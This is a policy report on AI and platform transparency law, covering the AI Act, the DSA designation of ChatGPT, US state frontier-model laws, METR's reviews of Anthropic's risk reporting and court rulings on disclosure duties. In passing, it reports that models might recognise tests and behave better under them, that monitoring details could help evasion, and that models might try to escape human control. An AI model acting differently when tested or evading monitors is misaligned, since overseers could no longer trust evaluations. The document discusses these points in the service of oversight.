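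The Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, has suggested concentrating on influential public data. This would protect people who post for a few friends, and might attract less opposition. Deciding what counts as influential is difficult. A rule based on followers, like the one in Meta's tool, would have excluded half the posts that Instagram recommended during two elections. A rule based on how many people saw a post would include a stranger's video that the algorithm had shown to a million users.

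## Applying these duties to developers of general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model writes whatever its users ask for, unlike a feed that ranks posts or a credit model that produces a score. Lawmakers have therefore mostly asked developers to disclose how they built and tested the model and what has gone wrong with it, rather than to explain particular answers. Most of these duties are less than two years old, and the most thorough outside review so far took place because the developer agreed to it.

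### Why rules for rankings and scores fit poorly

To calculate an impact ratio, an auditor needs a group of applicants and a record of whom the system selected. But people use a general-purpose model to draft wills, fix code and ask about chest pain, and no single rate describes how well it does all of these. An auditor can't test every use separately either, because customers keep finding new ones.

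Other firms also build products on the developer's model. A lender that uses it to assess loan applications owes applicants an explanation but didn't train the model, and the developer doesn't know who the applicants are.

The same request can also produce different answers. If a model refuses a request for dangerous instructions 97% of the time, someone who tries 50 times has a 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78% chance of getting them at least once, so a tester has to measure what a persistent user can obtain. A service that answers 500 million requests a day would still fail 5,000 times a day if its model failed only once in 100,000 requests. By the rule for sampling a decision log, it takes about 300,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that level.

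Even developers don't fully understand their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good test results may not carry over to ordinary use. A developer can't explain the parts of a model's logic that it doesn't understand, even if the law requires it to.

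### The duties now in law

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose models. Article 53 applies to nearly all developers with such models on the EU market. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with building weapons. The term has a different meaning in the DSA.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the higher tier if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over it.

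American states set the threshold for "frontier" models at 10²⁶ operations and reserve their main duties for developers with large revenues. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes New York's law, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Deadlines and maximum fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models, with exemptions for some open models | Keep technical documentation for authorities; inform firms that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data | In force since August 2025, or from August 2027 for older models; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
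| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft | Notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold; report incidents "without undue delay"; same fines |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Developers of general-purpose models | Supply documents on request; let the Commission evaluate the model | The Commission sets the deadline; same fines |
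| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Register; publish a safety framework; report incidents | From 1 January 2027; report incidents within 72 hours; $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
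| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A developer that learns to train an equally capable model with half the operations may drop below the threshold. The European Commission can still put such a model in the higher tier using other criteria, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the law.

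Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is broad enough to include the model's weights, though it doesn't mention them. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Neither article lets Commission officials enter a developer's offices, as the DSA does, so they may never see a document they don't know to ask for.

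The state laws rely more on publication, and their fines are small. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, while California's $1 million fine would be 0.002% of revenue. A developer might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to disclose something embarrassing, although withholding it would also risk the developer's reputation.

California lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, which at least preserves the evidence for a later investigation.

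Under California's law, the developer writes the safety framework that it must follow. If the Illinois auditors only check whether a company has kept its own promises, companies will find it easier to pass by making vague ones. The auditors will also need the power to criticise the framework itself.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer a question with or without searching the web. OpenAI must comply with the extra duties by January 2027, though PPC Land (2026) gives the deadline as the end of December.

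The designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million monthly search users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that these are only some of ChatGPT's users, and that most conversations may not involve a search. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated because of its social networking features rather than its messaging.

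OpenAI may still have to examine the chat function. Article 34 of the DSA covers risks from a service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function arguably qualifies. Suppose a teenager asks ChatGPT how to lose weight fast. If it searches the web and summarises a dangerous diet, the answer clearly falls under the DSA. If it gives the same advice from what it learned in training, OpenAI could argue that the search engine wasn't involved. The teenager wouldn't notice the difference, which is a good reason for the Commission to treat the chat function as a related system.

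The risk assessment should also cover which sources ChatGPT selects and cites, since that affects how many readers news publishers get. OpenAI recently announced that it would carry advertisements in Europe, so it will need a public advertising archive too.

Researchers can request data through the same two routes as for social media. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries divert readers from news sites. No approvals were known by mid-September, so AlgorithmWatch may have applied for access but not yet received it.

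OpenAI will also have to undergo yearly risk assessments and paid audits. If it follows the first platforms' timetable, the public will see an audit of ChatGPT around spring 2028. By then the company will probably have replaced the audited model several times.

The two EU laws also overlap. A recital in the AI Act suggests that when a model is part of a service designated under the DSA, authorities should presume that the developer has met the AI Act's corresponding risk duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. OpenAI could use this presumption to avoid doing similar work twice. But a DSA assessment of elections and teenagers' well-being reveals little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, so the Commission should apply the presumption to each risk separately.

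### What developers publish

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a project led by Stanford researchers, measures how much developers disclose. For the latest edition, published in December 2025, Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how each company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Each disclosure earns one point. They invited companies to submit information and searched for public material themselves when a company didn't.

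| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 58 |
| December 2025 | about 40 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people used their models and with what effects.

The fall in scores since 2024 partly reflects changes in the index. Its researchers revised the questions and added companies such as xAI. BigCode, an open research project that had led the 2024 edition with 85 points, was no longer included. But companies in both editions also disclosed less. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

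The scores measure disclosure rather than safety, so a company that publishes a frank account of a dangerous model can outscore one that keeps quiet about a harmless model. The researchers also can't generally check whether a disclosure is true, because that requires access to the company's internal evidence.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests frontier models, published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting in 2026. Anthropic controlled the terms, and they changed during the year.

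*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had intended. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after receiving its feedback.

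Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Other METR staff had much greater access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The evidence included data on the computing power used for different kinds of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a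 future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

In October, Anthropic formalised closer access for six METR staff. It gave them desks, company hardware and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, and kept no veto over publication of their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. It could still redact non-public information.

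In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

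The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed on this point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but omitted the uncertainty, which readers needed to judge whether the company was close to its threshold.

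### Why readers can't check METR's conclusion

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The published evidence leaves room for disagreement. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate from Anthropic's index of test scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. A reader who prefers 1.4 can't tell whether the hidden evidence would change their mind. Outsiders can't settle this by repeating the calculation with released models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could support the view that progress was steady apart from one sudden jump,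 but that the scores of unreleased models make this view untenable.

METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

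Readers have to trust METR's judgment for the rest. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would disqualify many of the people involved. METR's criticism of the August report is decent evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, but readers can't know what it would have written if it had no relationship to protect.

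### Voluntary or statutory access

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A thief with the weights could run the model without safeguards, and a detailed account of the monitoring would help people evade it. Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models. In May they probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a serious breach could expose several companies at once. Having evaluators work on the developer's site reduces this danger.

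The competition argument is harder to assess. If rivals could copy Anthropic's training methods, the whole industry might move faster, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. Those methods deserve protection. But a company can also use this argument to hide something inconvenient, and it is hard to see how a rival could use the information that Anthropic might have exceeded a factor of 2.

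At present, the developer decides whether its own redactions are justified. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey and tests of the models' research ability, but METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A regulator or independent expert could read the full text and reject redactions that protect only the company's image.

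Voluntary access can work quickly. METR published its findings a week after its eleven weeks at Anthropic ended, while the Commission's X recommender case is still open. Staff may also speak more freely to a visitor who can't fine their employer. Lawmakers also risk prescribing tests that soon become useless. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests.

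But developers are least likely to grant access voluntarily when the public most needs it. A developer with alarming results can refuse to admit outside evaluators, and one that has admitted them can later withdraw their access. Anthropic has announced plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, which would reduce the dependence on METR, but it would still be choosing its own reviewers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is imperfect because a bank can't tell those supervisors to leave.

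A law could guarantee access without specifying which methods reviewers must use. It could let the regulator choose the reviewers, bar the developer from editing their conclusions, and give the regulator an unredacted copy. If Cotra is right, even this may be too little. When experts disagree about how to interpret the evidence, a confidential report to one authority leaves most of them unable to help. The regulator should therefore publish as much of the evidence as it safely can, including test results that don't reveal how to build or misuse the model.

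The Commission could start without waiting for a new law. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask Anthropic for any information it needs to assess compliance, which could include the unredacted August report. If it thought the redactions had gone too far, it would at least have the full text to support its case.

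## Writing duties that survive legal and political challenge

Companies can fight a disclosure duty in court by arguing that it takes their trade secrets or, in the US, that it forces them to speak. Foreign governments may object that it breaks a trade agreement or singles out their companies. Drafters can't prevent these challenges, but past cases show which wording makes them more likely.

### What trade secret law protects

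EU and US law define a trade secret in almost the same way, as information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A scoring formula or a set of ranking weights can easily qualify. The law mainly protects the holder against people who obtain, use or reveal the secret improperly, and does not give companies a general right to withhold information from the state.

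The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive leaves in place laws that require companies, in the public interest, to disclose secrets to authorities or the public. It also protects people who reveal wrongdoing for the public's benefit. In trade secret lawsuits, judges can restrict who sees the documents, but at least one person from each side and their lawyers must have access. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does not restrict lawful government activity, and it protects someone who tells an official or a lawyer in confidence about a suspected breach of the law. Both laws generally allow people to study a product they have lawfully acquired, so outside testing seldom infringes a trade secret, though a contract may forbid it.

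The US Constitution adds another limit by requiring the government to pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such property can include trade secrets. A pesticide maker could claim compensation if officials disclosed data it had submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but not if it had submitted the data after the law warned that disclosure was possible.

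Elon Musk's company xAI used this argument against California's AB 2013, which has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026. The judge accepted that dataset details could in theory be trade secrets, but Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that xAI's claim was too general and abstract to succeed as written. The law firm Jones Walker thinks the claim could still strengthen because AB 2013 also covers older systems, whose developers had no warning when they invested. A drafter can reduce this risk by covering only future systems or by asking for less detail about existing ones.

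The Institute for Law & AI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have published their summaries. This makes it harder to argue that no developer can comply without revealing its secrets, although a company could comply by being vague.

### Loomis and the Houston teachers

In 2013, police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to lesser charges. Before sentencing him, the judge received his high scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its maker treated how the program weighted its inputs as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how it had calculated his scores.

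In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence, although the trial judge had considered his score from COMPAS, a risk-assessment program. Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the program, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court required future COMPAS reports to carry written warnings, including that the program's weights are secret and that some studies had raised the question of whether it overstates the risk that minority offenders will reoffend. These warnings are of limited use to a judge who doesn't know how far to discount the score.

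Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program that estimates how much each teacher has improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. The program's owner, SAS, kept the code secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. In 2017 a federal court let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check for errors. The judge did not make SAS reveal anything. He reasoned that if an agency can't use a secret algorithm fairly, it should stop using the algorithm, and the company can keep its secret. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

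The companies' secrets were similar, but the Wisconsin judges treated COMPAS as one factor among several, whereas an EVAAS score could by itself get a teacher dismissed. This distinction gives agencies an incentive to describe every score as just one factor, however they use it in practice. In Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's Court of Justice avoided choosing between full disclosure and full secrecy by having an authority or judge see the secret and decide how much to disclose.

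Legislators can deal with the problem earlier, when an agency buys the software. They could forbid agencies to use a program for serious decisions unless the contract lets an independent expert recalculate any disputed result. A vendor that objects can decline the contract, so it would have little basis to claim that the state took its property.

### When a disclosure becomes compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that judges apply to disclosure laws:

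- Strict scrutiny is the default. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and not be more extensive than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the easiest to pass. It applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information. The duty must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

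The last test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would pay no fees if they lost. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could make him add that they might still owe court costs. Since then, companies have argued about what counts as uncontroversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have rejected mandatory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk.

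California's AB 587 failed the strictest test. It required large social media companies to tell the state twice a year whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The companies also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category and what they did about them. The penalty was up to $15,000 per violation per day.

In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked these provisions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2024) wrote that a company's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, but that its opinions about contested categories were not. California had argued that a company without a definition could say so. Smith replied that even this would reveal the company's position on a political dispute. He also thought California could have asked for less, such as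 whether a company moderates a category, without requiring a definition. The court did not decide whether the state could require companies to explain how their automated moderation works or how they respond to user complaints.

Other rulings suggest where the line runs:

| Law | What companies must disclose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California's children's design code | Whether their products could expose children to harmful content, and how they will reduce the risk | Ninth Circuit blocked the reports in August 2024 |
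| Colorado's social media warnings | How social media affects young people's brains and health | Trial court blocked it in November 2025 |
| California's AB 2013 | Sources, size and type of AI training data | Trial court refused to block it in March 2026; xAI has appealed |
| New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act | How they deal with hate speech, extremism and disinformation | Trial court dismissed X's challenge in August 2026 |

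The ruling on the children's design code matters most for anyone hoping to copy the DSA's risk assessments. According to the AEI, the Ninth Circuit objected that the reports would turn companies into "censors for the State". It made no difference that the state would have kept the reports confidential. An American version of Article 34 would probably meet the same objection, at least where it requires companies to assess the effects of lawful speech.

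The judge in the Colorado case thought the state could have given minors the health information itself (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media*). A lawsuit in October challenged a similar warning law in California (Bilyk, 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*).

AB 2013 requires developers to publish factual summaries about their products. The judge in xAI's case thought consumers could reasonably use these summaries to compare AI models, for example to see whether a developer had trained a model on medical data. However, he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* test. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning later, if it can prove that the summaries are of little use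 to consumers. California should therefore collect evidence that people use them.

New York's success is harder to reconcile with *X Corp. v. Bonta*, because its law closely resembles AB 587. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026) reports that the judge read the law as only requiring companies "to speak truthfully about their offerings". New York is in a different federal circuit, whose appeals court has said that moderation policies may be controversial, but "the fact that they are what they are is not". Until the Supreme Court settles the disagreement, drafters elsewhere would be wise to follow the Ninth Circuit's stricter approach.

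### Is a ranking speech?

Laws that restrict how platforms rank posts may also conflict with the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited platforms' power to remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. It also said that Facebook and YouTube make protected editorial choices, much like a newspaper, when they decide which posts to include in a feed and in what order. It left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

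In August 2026 a California judge considered a challenge by Meta, TikTok and Google to a state law that bars platforms from giving children personalised feeds without a parent's consent. TikTok argued that its feed conveys a message, roughly "we think you will find it informative and/or entertaining". Judge Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, was not persuaded. He found that the companies rely on software to predict what will keep users engaged, and described the result as a mirror of users' own interests. He did not think the engineers' choice of engagement as the goal made the feed expressive.

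MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026) reports that a group of law professors has since told the Ninth Circuit that the First Amendment does protect judgments about which messages belong together. They have a point, because real feeds mix prediction with policy, such as X's choice of ranking weights and filters. Davila's reasoning fits the prediction much better than the filters. A law limiting which personal data ranking software may use therefore has a better chance of surviving a challenge than one limiting which subjects it may promote.

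*Moody* matters less for a duty to publish facts about a feed than for a duty to justify how the feed is ranked. If ranking is an editorial choice, requiring a platform to justify it resembles requiring a newspaper to defend its front page.

### Disclosures with a better chance

Under these rulings, a duty is more likely to survive if it requires a company to report what it already does, in its own terms. Asking how many posts the company demoted last month is safer than asking how it protects users from divisive content. The state can also ask how many users appealed and how often they won, without listing any kinds of speech.

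Even factual duties can fail if they are too burdensome. Florida tried to make platforms give users a detailed reason for each post removed, with damages of up to $100,000 per claim. If a platform removed 5 million posts a day and courts found one explanation in 100,000 inadequate, it could owe up to 50 × $100,000 = $5 million for a single day. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, thought such liability would discourage platforms from moderating at all. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court set aside that ruling for other reasons but suggested that the lower court had used the right test. The DSA requires similar explanations, so this is another European duty that American states can't simply copy.

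A trial court blocked an Arkansas law that required platforms to show parents how their children used a service. To comply, platforms would have had to collect age information from every visitor. A reporting duty is safer from legal challenge if the company can meet it with data it already holds.

The definition of who must comply can also make a law vulnerable in court. The Congressional Research Service describes a Virginia law on minors' screen time that exempted news, sports and entertainment sites. A court applied strict scrutiny because the exemptions depended on subject matter. A threshold based on the number of users avoids this problem.

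Minnesota's law will test how much detail about ranking a state can demand. According to the Star Tribune's *'Speech-police regime'*, it requires platforms to disclose their specific algorithms. NetChoice (2025), a trade association for internet companies, sued in June 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes trade secrets and demands worldwide data. Limiting the data to users in Minnesota would easily fix the last complaint.

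### Source code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements restrict a government's power to demand source code. Countries originally wanted these clauses mainly to stop other governments, especially China's, from making foreign companies hand over technology in exchange for market access. The clauses can also affect laws written to protect the public.

Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which took effect in 2020, bars each country from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" owned by a company from another member country "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of that software. The ban also covers an algorithm expressed in the code. A regulator or court may still require a company to provide the code or algorithm "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding",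 with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

A Canadian regulator investigating an American lender's software for discrimination can demand the code. But if Canada required every lender to give its code to a private auditor before using the software, the US could object that this is a condition of use and that the auditor is not a regulator. The lender couldn't enforce the clause itself, because only governments can bring disputes, but Canada might face tariffs if it lost to the US. As with the AI Act's rules on source code, it is unclear whether the clause covers a trained model's weights.

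Trade agreements that restrict governments from demanding source code allow different exceptions. The EU's 2020 agreement with the UK lets courts, competition authorities and regulators responsible for users' safety online demand it. The clause in the 2018 Trans-Pacific trade agreement covers only mass-market software but has no comparable exception for investigations. In October 2023 the US stopped supporting a source code clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, partly to leave room for regulating its own technology companies. A negotiator who accepts such a clause should make sure it permits routine inspections as well as specific investigations, and lets regulators appoint outside experts.

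### American pressure on the Digital Services Act

The US government has opposed the DSA with trade threats and visa bans as well as legal arguments. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose digital rules burden American companies. In August the EU and the US agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. Days later Trump again threatened tariffs and also limits on chip exports.

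After the Commission fined X that December, the US trade office named European companies, including Spotify, SAP and Mistral, that might face fees or restrictions. A week later, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. One was Thierry Breton, who had overseen the DSA as a European commissioner. The others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The Commission condemned the bans and said it would respond if necessary to defend its right to make its own rules. In 2026 the Commission has continued to open cases and designate American services, while the US government is joining X's court case against the fine.

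A 2023 law also lets the EU retaliate when a foreign country uses trade measures to force a change in EU policy. Retaliation would need the support of a large majority of member states, some of which have more to lose from a trade war than others.

American critics have a weak case that the law protects European business by burdening its competitors. The stricter rules do affect many American services, partly because some American companies run several, but the threshold is the same for every company. Peers counts nearly half of the designated companies as non-American, and the Commission has fined two Chinese companies, Temu and AliExpress, more than it fined X.

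The objection about speech is more serious. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, replied in July 2026 that many of the accusations misrepresent the law and that critics generalise from individual enforcement problems. The DSA doesn't ban any opinion, and X's fine did not concern anything people had posted. But Article 34 makes platforms assess effects on "civic discourse", which is hard to do without judging lawful speech. In the TikTok case, the Commission wants the company to change how it recommends legal videos. Breton also gave critics a good example in August 2024, when he published a letter reminding Musk of X's duties under the DSA shortly before Musk interviewed Trump on the platform. The Commission said he had not cleared the letter with his colleagues.

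The EU is entitled to balance free speech and public safety differently from American courts. It could still make its position easier to defend by specifying in enforcement decisions which design feature or process was at fault, and by keeping politicians from commenting on particular speakers.

### Two drafts compared

Suppose a legislature wants to know whether feeds trap people in rabbit holes. One draft says:

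*Every social media platform, except news and sports services, must give its source code to an approved auditor before offering a personalised feed. Twice a year it must publish an assessment of how the feed spreads harmful or divisive content, as defined in this Act, and explain every decision to demote a post.*

Another says:

*Twice a year, a platform with at least five million users here must publish the share of them for whom one topic, whatever it is, made up more than 30 of any 100 posts in a row. It must use its existing topic labels and data. The regulator may obtain source code, in confidence, for a specific investigation.*

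The first is likely to fail and the second has a good chance of standing:

| | First draft | Second draft | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the platform reports | Its view of harm | A count | US courts accept facts about a product more readily than opinions |
| Who defines the categories | The state | The platform | The platform doesn't have to adopt the state's view of contested speech |
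| Amount of work | An explanation for every demoted post | One figure from existing records | An excessive burden can defeat even a factual duty |
| Access to source code | A private auditor gets it before launch | The regulator gets it during an investigation | Confidential access better protects trade secrets, and trade agreements often allow it |
| Who must comply | Depends on subject matter | Depends on size | Exemptions by subject invite strict scrutiny, and a size threshold is easier to defend against charges of bias |

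The second draft is legally safer but would provide less useful information. A platform could split "dieting" into "recipes", "fasting" and "exercise" so that no single topic passes 30 posts. The legislature could make that harder by requiring the platform to publish its list of labels and to report the figure under both the old and new labels whenever they change.
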